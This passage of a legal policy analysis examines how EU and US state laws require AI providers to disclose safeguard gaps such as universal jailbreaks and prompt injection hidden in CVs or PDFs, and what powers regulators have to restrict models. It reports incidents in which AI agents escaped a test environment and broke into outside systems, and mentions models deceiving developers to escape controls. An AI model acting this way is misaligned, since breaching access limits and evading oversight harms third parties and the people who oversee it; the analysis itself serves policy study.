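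The Model Report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold, a requirement that is particularly useful for known gaps. If the provider later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it must update the report and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. Under the Code, near misses can be such grounds. But the provider only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", so the five days start when it completes its own review, which could be weeks after it learned of a jailbreak.

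Signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and only if and to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Removing the wording of an attack is sensible, but a provider could use the same exception to leave out the fact that the attack exists.

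The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". The provider has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its parameters; ten days for a death; and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

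### When a jailbreak counts as a software vulnerability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, has much shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

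The act doesn't exempt AI products, but many fall outside its scope. It covers products, including downloadable apps, and remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. A chatbot's phone app is plausibly covered, along with the model behind it. A model that customers reach only through a website or a programming interface is probably a service, which falls under other cybersecurity law.

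Even for a covered product, the manufacturer must report a weakness only if it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited that weakness in a system without the owner's permission. Prompt injection fits this definition fairly well, since an outsider takes control of someone else's assistant. Jailbreaks fit it less well, because the user has permission to use the model and defeats a limit on its answers. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether the act requires them to report a jailbreak.

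Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability will matter more from December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements begin. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, to the extent this applies given their risk assessment. If every jailbreak counted, no provider could honestly claim that its language model had none. The answer also affects compliance with the AI Act, because the omnibus treats a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

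### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new or substantially modified model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. The report might include a safeguard gap that is relevant to catastrophic risk and known at launch, but a gap found a month later can wait until the next model's report.

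Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable public authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, requires no injury, but none of the four covers a jailbreak that nobody has used.

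SB 53 also affects known gaps in less direct ways. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must follow their own published frameworks. If a large developer commits in its framework to telling the state about universal jailbreaks, failing to do so is a violation with a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred.

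New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and a similar list of reportable incidents. Providers must report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

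The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have gone further by counting "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could have met that test even if no one had been harmed. The amendments that brought the act into line with California's removed this provision, which was the closest either state had come to requiring providers to report incidents that caused no harm. Providers in Illinois also have to determine whether an incident must involve injury or loss to be reportable under SB 315.

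### The duties compared

| Rule and starting date | What triggers disclosure | Recipient and deadline | Does a known gap without harm count? | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 13 (December 2027 or August 2028) | Known or foreseeable circumstances affecting security | Deployers, in the instructions for use | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 20 (December 2027 or August 2028) | The system breaks the rules or presents a risk | Deployers and national authorities, immediately | Yes, if the risk exceeds what is acceptable | €15 million or 3% |
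| AI Act, Article 53 (August 2025) | A company wants to build on the model | That company; 14 days from a request under the Code | Partly, as a "limitation" | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code's deadlines (August 2025) | Serious incident | AI Office, in 2 to 15 days | No | €15 million or 3% |
| Code of Practice, Model Report update (voluntary) | The case for accepting the risk no longer holds | AI Office, 5 business days after the update is final | Yes, if the gap is serious enough | None of its own |
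| Cyber Resilience Act (September 2026) | Active exploitation by a malicious actor | Response team and ENISA, first warning in 24 hours | No | €15 million or 2.5% |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Critical safety incident | State emergency office, 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No, except for a model's deception of its developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No, with a similar exception | $1 million, then $3 million |

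### A serious jailbreak with no known victim

In October 2026, an outside researcher emails a large American provider about a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. The provider reproduces it the same afternoon and finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has used it. The provider sells the model in Europe, has signed the Code, and exceeds California's computing and revenue thresholds.

California requires no incident report, because the jailbreak has injured nobody and the model has not deceived its developer. The provider still has to check its public statements. If its website says that no universal jailbreak is known, that claim could become a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk if left up. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and its list of incidents wouldn't cover this case even if it had.

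The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a report either, since a researcher who tests a model and tells its maker what they found isn't a malicious actor. The maker may notify the authorities voluntarily. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the maker to assess and mitigate the risk, but there is no serious incident to report.

This leaves the Model Report. If the provider told the AI Office that cyber risk was acceptable because its filters stopped almost all dangerous requests, a universal jailbreak undermines that justification, and the provider must update the report. If it relied mainly on identity checks and account bans, it can argue that its justification still holds. Whether an update is due therefore depends largely on what the provider wrote before launch. A regulator that wants to be told about universal jailbreaks could press providers to list them among the conditions that would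 invalidate the justification, which would make it much harder for them to argue that no update was due.

Article 53 may also require the company to revise the documentation it gives businesses that build on the model, because it must keep that documentation up to date. The article doesn't specify how quickly the company must make these revisions.

Suppose a criminal now uses the jailbreak to steal $2 million. In Europe, the theft may count as serious harm to property, which would give the company 15 days to report it under the Code. If the product falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company may have only 24 hours. California still requires no report, because nobody is hurt and the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold.

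The result also changes if the jailbreak makes an image generator produce realistic nude pictures of real people. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus bans systems for which this is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless they have reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". The recitals include the circumvention of safeguards, so a researcher's report could oblige the provider to act before there is any victim. Breaching the ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The provider must correct the gap but need not tell the public or the regulator about it.

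The laws use harm as the threshold for incident reporting, so providers don't have to report a jailbreak that gives anyone expert help with a biological weapon as an incident until somebody uses the help. Some threshold is practical, because FAR.AI's red-teamer built hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 alone, and a regulator who received a separate report on each would struggle to find the dangerous ones. But this is an argument for a threshold based on how severe the jailbreak is, rather than on whether it has already caused harm.

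### How a warning reaches the deployer

Disclosures serve companies that use AI systems as well as regulators. A bank that uses a CV-scoring tool usually buys it from a software company, which rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google. To protect itself against hidden instructions in CVs, the bank needs information that originates with the model provider.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this chain with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for a recruitment system built on another company's model. The software company is legally responsible for the finished system but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, before or after launch. The bank then struggles to oversee the tool because its supplier doesn't fully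 understand it.

The first link is Article 53, which entitles the software company to a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the duty underspecified. A model provider could describe strong performance across many tasks, add a general caveat that safeguards can fail, and claim to have complied. The software company has few ways under the act to demand more. The Code's 14-day deadline helps only a company that knows to ask, and no rule requires the model provider to alert every customer when a new gap appears.

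Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25(4) will require the software company and its model supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. This duty covers general-purpose models, including open-source ones, but suppliers of other free and open-source components are exempt. The omnibus added fines for breaching the duty. A start-up that buys access on a large provider's standard terms may still have little say over the agreement's contents.

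A different rule applies when a company turns a finished general-purpose system, such as an office chatbot, into a high-risk one and so becomes the new provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must cooperate with the new one, which includes, where relevant, informing it about "known limitations and failure modes". This wording describes known gaps almost exactly, and the duty applies even if no harm has occurred. But it does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one.

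One line in the terms of service might be enough to exempt a provider from sharing its system's flaws under Article 25(2). The Commission takes a stricter view of a related question in draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues discuss. Under the draft, a provider can't keep its general-purpose system out of the high-risk category with a disclaimer alone if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the Commission applied the same test to Article 25(2), a provider that advertises a system for hiring could not use the small print to avoid sharing the system's flaws.

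The last disclosure duty in the sequence is in Article 13, which requires the software company to write instructions for the bank. The company can pass on only what it knows, so if the model provider disclosed a general weakness to injection but not that text hidden in PDF files is especially effective, the bank won't learn to check its PDFs. Telling the AI Office doesn't solve this, because the office must keep information it obtains under Article 55 confidential, including trade secrets.

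Model providers also need information from the companies downstream, because they can't foresee every combination of tools and permissions that customers will create. The bank may be the first to notice that strange CVs get high scores. From December 2027, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk must inform the provider and the national authority and suspend its use. For this system, the provider is the software company. Unless the software company's contract requires it to pass the warning on, the company that trained the model may never hear of it, leaving other customers using the same model with the same gap.

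## Which powers governments have to restrict deployment

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, ranging from requesting documents to recalling a model. By early December 2026 it had publicly used only the weakest of these powers and had not restricted any model. The United States has no general statute that requires a licence to release a model, and its government relied on export-control law when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

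### The EU procedure for general-purpose models

The AI Office usually begins with informal technical dialogues with providers and may turn to formal powers when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

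The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask for an information request if it explains why it needs the information. A business that builds on a model can also complain about the model's provider, and a commentary on Mondaq predicts that well-supported complaints will lead to inquiries. The software company that sells a CV-scoring tool could therefore complain if its supplier won't explain the model's flaws.

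The second step is an evaluation, in which the AI Office or outside experts test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it requested was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in the most capable models. An investigation of systemic risk will typically follow an alert from the scientific panel. Article 90, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, lets the panel send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

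The evaluators can get deep access to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lists the model's parameters, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. With this access, evaluators could test the model and each filter separately to find out which layer of the defences failed, which an outsider who sees only the final answer can't do.

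PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the draft gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The final text requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, but its article on access still gives providers no procedure to contest the terms beforehand.

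At the third step, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative. The Commission can also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes such a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A provider might commit, for example, to keep a cyber filter running and to report every universal jailbreak within five days. For a gap that nobody can close permanently, binding commitments are a better fit than a recall because they stay in force while the model remains on sale. If the provider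 breaks them, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

The final step is a fine, which the Commission can impose only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds listed in the European Commission's *Article 101* include breaking the act, ignoring an information request, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the draft, and can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed.

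### What the Commission must find before a recall

Under Article 93, the European Commission can request mitigation measures only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission's text requires no specific finding for restriction, withdrawal or recall. Those requests need only be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to every request under the article.

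Read literally, this has the odd result that the Commission would need more evidence to request a better filter than to request a recall. Suppose the AI Office learns from a provider's documents that a universal jailbreak defeats the model's cyber filters. The Commission can't use its power to request compliance, because that power covers Articles 53 and 54 but not the duty to mitigate systemic risk in Article 55. It can't request mitigation until it has evaluated the model, but it could apparently request a recall immediately.

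A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works. The safer interpretation is that a recall requires at least the level of concern that mitigation does, plus a reason to think mitigation would fail. A cautious Commission would therefore evaluate the model before ordering a recall, so the power is slower to use than it looks.

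Article 93 also refers to requests rather than orders. If a provider refuses, the Commission's remedy under the act is a fine, which could reach €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as the refusal lasted, but only in a sentence about setting the amount. It doesn't expressly give the Commission the power to impose them.

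### Emergency measures

The procedural regulation adds a faster route. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Its Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, based on a first look at the evidence.

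The second condition makes it hard for the Commission to act on residual risk. A provider may have tested its model properly, reported the gap and added the best filters available, yet still be selling a dangerous model. If the provider has broken no rule, the Commission can't use its emergency power, however urgent the danger. The Commission could argue that a severe gap is itself a failure to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55. That argument is stronger if competitors have already closed the same gap, as FAR.AI's comparison of four companies suggests some have.

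The legal basis for interim measures is also open to challenge. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention them. The Commission created the power in a regulation that the AI Act authorised it to adopt for "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards. A provider could argue that removing a product from the market is much more than a procedural detail. A court might uphold the power, but the first provider to face such an order would have good reason to challenge it in court.

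Providers have a right to be heard, though not always before the measure takes effect. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that article, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

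Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all decisions the Commission takes under the act. A legal challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a provider that wants to keep selling in the meantime has to ask the court for a temporary order.

### Systems that comply and still present a risk

National authorities will be able to act on high-risk systems even when those systems comply with the rules. Article 82, in RGPD's *Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, applies when an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk without undue delay, and may set a deadline.

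This limits the freedom that Article 9 gives providers to decide which residual risks are acceptable. Suppose the maker of a CV-scoring tool has judged the risk from hidden text acceptable, documented it and warned its customers. If applicants then hide text so often that honest candidates miss out on jobs, the maker can't defend itself by saying it followed every rule.

Article 82 requires measures that ensure the system "no longer presents that risk", which is difficult if prompt injection has no complete fix. Authorities are more likely to use the product-law definition of "risk" described earlier, which covers only unacceptable danger, than to count any risk at all, which would require them to remove every system that reads strangers' documents. Under the product-law definition, Article 82 moves the decision about what is acceptable from the provider to a public authority but sets no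 numerical threshold.

The power applies to little until the postponed high-risk rules take effect. From then on, an authority that receives a report of a serious incident will also have to take appropriate measures within seven days, under the act's incident-reporting rules in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

The AI Office supervises some AI systems itself. According to Mondaq, these are systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model would qualify. The AI Office can inspect these providers' premises and interview people. Its procedural rules for such cases were still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommended changes.

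The omnibus's ban on systems that make nude images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, already depends directly on the quality of safeguards. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that the recitals accept state-of-the-art measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of prohibited images, so a provider doesn't have to prove that no jailbreak works.

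The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and that individuals can also go directly to court. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for cyber or biological misuse, but they would have to decide how reliable the safeguards must be. "State of the art" is a weak standard if the best available filters fail within hours.

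### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he may have seen the requests.

The requests fell into two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Some coverage confused the two. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the replies from more than 30 companies as concerning safety and security. If Mondaq's account is right, the requests to those companies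 were an effort to enforce copyright and transparency rules, and are little evidence of scrutiny of safeguards.

Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request. But Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply the information, and Article 101 allows fines if they don't. A provider that relied on the title could have ignored a binding request by mistake.

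The Commission made its strongest public statement on 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Regnier was describing an existing power under Article 93 and didn't announce that the Commission would use it.

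Two incidents from the summer have brought the Commission closest to formal action. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient.

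The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

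As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no restriction, withdrawal, recall or fine under its powers over general-purpose models. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't use them, but the first step has been slow, with replies arriving nearly six weeks after Euronews reported the requests. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues allows itself one month to respond to a universal jailbreak. On this timetable, the Commission would still be waiting for documents when that month ended.

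Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The office can also draw on the scientific panel's 60 experts. According to Cornelißen, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. The Commission later said it had sent the two companies only information requests, so these tests were presumably not a formal evaluation under Article 92, but they still give the EU some evidence that doesn't come from the providers.

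These powers do not yet apply to older models. PPC Land reports that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What US officials can do

The federal government can influence a release, but no general safety statute lets it forbid one. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 covers government access to models before release and a clearinghouse for collecting and sharing reports of software vulnerabilities. Officials with early access could learn of a safeguard gap before customers start using the model. But an executive order directs federal agencies and can't give them new authority over private companies. Officials who found a serious gap would have to persuade the provider to wait, or find an existing statute that applied.

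Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the companies' commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Officials can't use the accord to stop a release because it is voluntary. However, an auditor might find that a company's public claims about its safeguards are false, and state law could then apply.

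California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly through disclosure duties and civil penalties. Neither creates an administrative procedure for suspending or recalling a model. A provider that accurately reports a dangerous gap, follows its own published framework and keeps selling the model has broken none of the duties described earlier. California has more leverage over a large developer whose framework promises to withhold models above a certain level of risk, because releasing such a model would break the framework and expose the developer to a civil penalty.

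A licensing law would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that a model was safe enough before selling it. The EU doesn't have such a law for general-purpose models either. Signatories of the Code of Practice submit a Model Report but don't have to wait for approval before selling the model.

### The regimes compared

| | Article 93 request (EU) | Interim measure (EU) | Article 82 order (EU, high-risk systems) | State laws (California, New York) |
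| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Systemic risk, for mitigation; "necessary and appropriate", for restriction or recall | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | The system complies but still presents a risk | Breach of a disclosure duty or, for example, of the company's own framework |
| Standard of proof | Serious and substantiated concern, for mitigation; none stated for recall | Prima facie finding | Finding after an evaluation | Civil proof in court |
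| Speed | No deadline; mitigation needs an evaluation first | Before proceedings open | Without undue delay, by a date the authority may set | As long as a lawsuit takes |
| Right to be heard | Normally at least ten working days | Possibly only afterwards | Normally before the order | Full defence in court |
| Review | EU Court of Justice | EU Court of Justice | National courts | State courts |
| Exit condition | Binding commitments can end the case; none stated for lifting a recall | None stated | The system no longer presents the risk | Payment of the penalty; the model stays on sale |

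The EU can act quickly against a provider that seems to have broken the rules, but more slowly against a model that is dangerous even though its provider complied. Residual risks will often involve compliant providers. For example, a universal jailbreak can suddenly appear in a model whose provider fully followed the Code, and the Commission would then have to evaluate the model or defend a recall under the vague wording of Article 93.

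None of the EU's powers over general-purpose models includes conditions for when a restricted model may return. If the provider had to show that no bypass existed, the model might never return, because no test can prove that. A workable condition would need a measurable target, such as a minimum number of hours that experts spend testing the model without finding a universal jailbreak. The Commission should include such a target in any restriction it orders. Without one, the provider doesn't know what to fix, and the Commission may face pressure to lift the restriction for reasons unrelated to safety.

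### Models used only inside a company

A company can run a model for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The lawyers Constantin cites say that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

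*Deep dive into the AI Act* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes both parts of the Act's research exemption. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 97 adds that the definition of a general-purpose model shouldn't cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

Andrš argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the act. One argument for this view is that the research exemption covers only models used for the "sole" purpose of research, which excludes a model that also writes code for the company's commercial products. Recital 97 partly supports this view, because it exempts purely internal processes only if they aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should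 always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't create a duty.

The Commission may not need to settle this question to act against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell models with systemic risk in Europe, and Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate risks from developing those models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the summer's incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if the model that escaped was an early version of one the company later sold than if it was a separate research model the company never intended to release.

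Even if the act covers internal models, the power to recall them would achieve little. Restriction, withdrawal and recall under Article 93 all concern a model's availability on the market, and a model that only employees use was never on the market. The Commission would instead have to evaluate the model and request mitigation, such as stronger isolation from the internet.

SB 53 addresses internal use more directly by requiring large developers to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of how they assess that risk. California officials may therefore know more than European officials about models available only inside the company, although SB 53 gives them no procedure for shutting one down.

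### Whose definition of safety the regulator applies

Before restricting a model, a regulator has to decide that it is too dangerous, and at present most of the available criteria are the providers' own. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces the EU AI Act using definitions it has little power over. Providers choose what counts as safe, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, then present these choices as technical ones.

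One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice because it overstates the danger. But a provider that counted refusals as failures could report much lower capability for an identical model, and a regulator comparing the two reports would draw the wrong conclusion about which model to restrict.

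In a second example, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its trained tendency to behave as intended. OpenAI decided for itself how much loss of monitoring was acceptable in its own product, a judgement that more testing can't replace.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where providers make such judgements. Providers would have to explain their choice at each point, but the AI Office wouldn't dictate it. She considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic because the technology changes so fast. Her proposal would make providers easier to compare and help the AI Office notice when one company's choices are consistently more lenient than the others'. But it wouldn't establish when the Commission should restrict a model, because it would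 only record the thresholds that providers chose.

The law leaves the Commission more independence than current practice suggests. Article 92 lets it run its own tests, and it can request mitigation based on its own "serious and substantiated concern", whatever level of risk the provider has accepted. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, Martino Lena reports. Better access would make the Commission less dependent on providers for facts, but it would still depend on them for standards unless it stated in advance what level of risk it considers unacceptable, for example how much expert effort a universal jailbreak for biological weapons should take. It could do that in guidance, without a new law, and providers would then know before launch which test results might lead to a restriction.

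## The incentives to disclose and the decision to restrict

When a regulator announces which test results might lead to a restriction, providers learn which results could harm them if reported. Most of the evidence about a model's gaps comes from its provider, so a provider that reports a serious gap may give the regulator grounds to suspend its product. The provider can avoid this by not reporting the gap, or by never testing for it.

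A provider that cares only about money will disclose a known gap when

q × C < d × P

Here q is the chance that disclosure leads to a restriction, and C is the provider's loss from that restriction. If the provider conceals a gap, d is the chance that someone later discovers it, and P is the provider's loss from that discovery.

In an invented example, a provider that discloses a gap in its safeguards faces a 30% chance of a suspension that would cost $200 million, so disclosure costs $60 million on average. If the provider stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes the gap. The provider would then lose $250 million, $200 million from the suspension and $50 million from a penalty for concealment. Silence therefore costs $50 million on average, less than disclosure. If the chance of exposure rises to 30%, silence costs $75 million on average and disclosure is cheaper. The two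 choices cost the same when the chance of exposure is 24%.

Executives may also disclose to prevent harm or obey the law. The formula omits these motives, but it shows which numbers a lawmaker can change. It also suggests that providers will be least willing to report their worst gaps. If a gap is so serious that disclosure has an 80% chance of leading to suspension, disclosing costs $160 million on average, and a 30% chance of discovery is no longer enough to make it worthwhile. Attackers may well expose such a gap by using it, but disclosure would then come too late to prevent that attack.

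### Making silence more expensive than disclosure

The table changes one part of the example at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | What changes | Average cost of disclosing | Average cost of silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Starting case | $60m | $50m |
| Audits | Chance of discovery rises from 20% to 30% | $60m | $75m |
| Whistleblower protection | Chance of discovery rises from 20% to 25% | $60m | $62.5m |
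| Concealment penalty | Penalty rises from $50m to $150m | $60m | $70m |
| Safe harbour | Cost of a restriction after disclosure falls from $200m to $140m, because the provider no longer faces fines for the gap it reported | $42m | $50m |
| Graduated restrictions | Regulator imposes a $50m condition in 90% of cases instead of a $200m suspension in 30% | $45m | $50m |

Audits help only if the auditor can see what the provider would prefer to hide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information, and it defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Current best practice reaches the lowest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two not yet feasible.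 Today's audits may therefore catch careless providers much more often than dishonest ones.

Outsiders find gaps when companies give them access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite a staff member of the AI evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic agreed to that test, and a company with something to hide could refuse one unless the law required it.

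The people who run the tests know the results, so whistleblowers can reveal what an auditor never sees. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of legislative proposals from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommends anonymous internal reporting channels for employees and contractors and a ban on contracts that stop them from going to the authorities. Including contractors matters because companies hire outside testers to look for jailbreaks.

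Penalties for concealment have to be large to change the result. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would add only $200,000 to the average cost of silence in the starting case. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be more than enough for a very large company, if the law required the company to disclose the gap. Anthropic also wants penalties to grow with revenue and repeated violations.

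*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that governments will have to require some disclosure, because neither insurers nor voluntary schemes are likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations.

"Safe harbour" can mean several kinds of legal protection. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested protecting companies that report risks early, because they may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Brundage and colleagues want to protect outside researchers and auditors who act in good faith, which would make discovery more likely without excusing the provider. Anthropic opposes a broader version, in which a company that complied with federal safety rules would be immune from lawsuits under state law.

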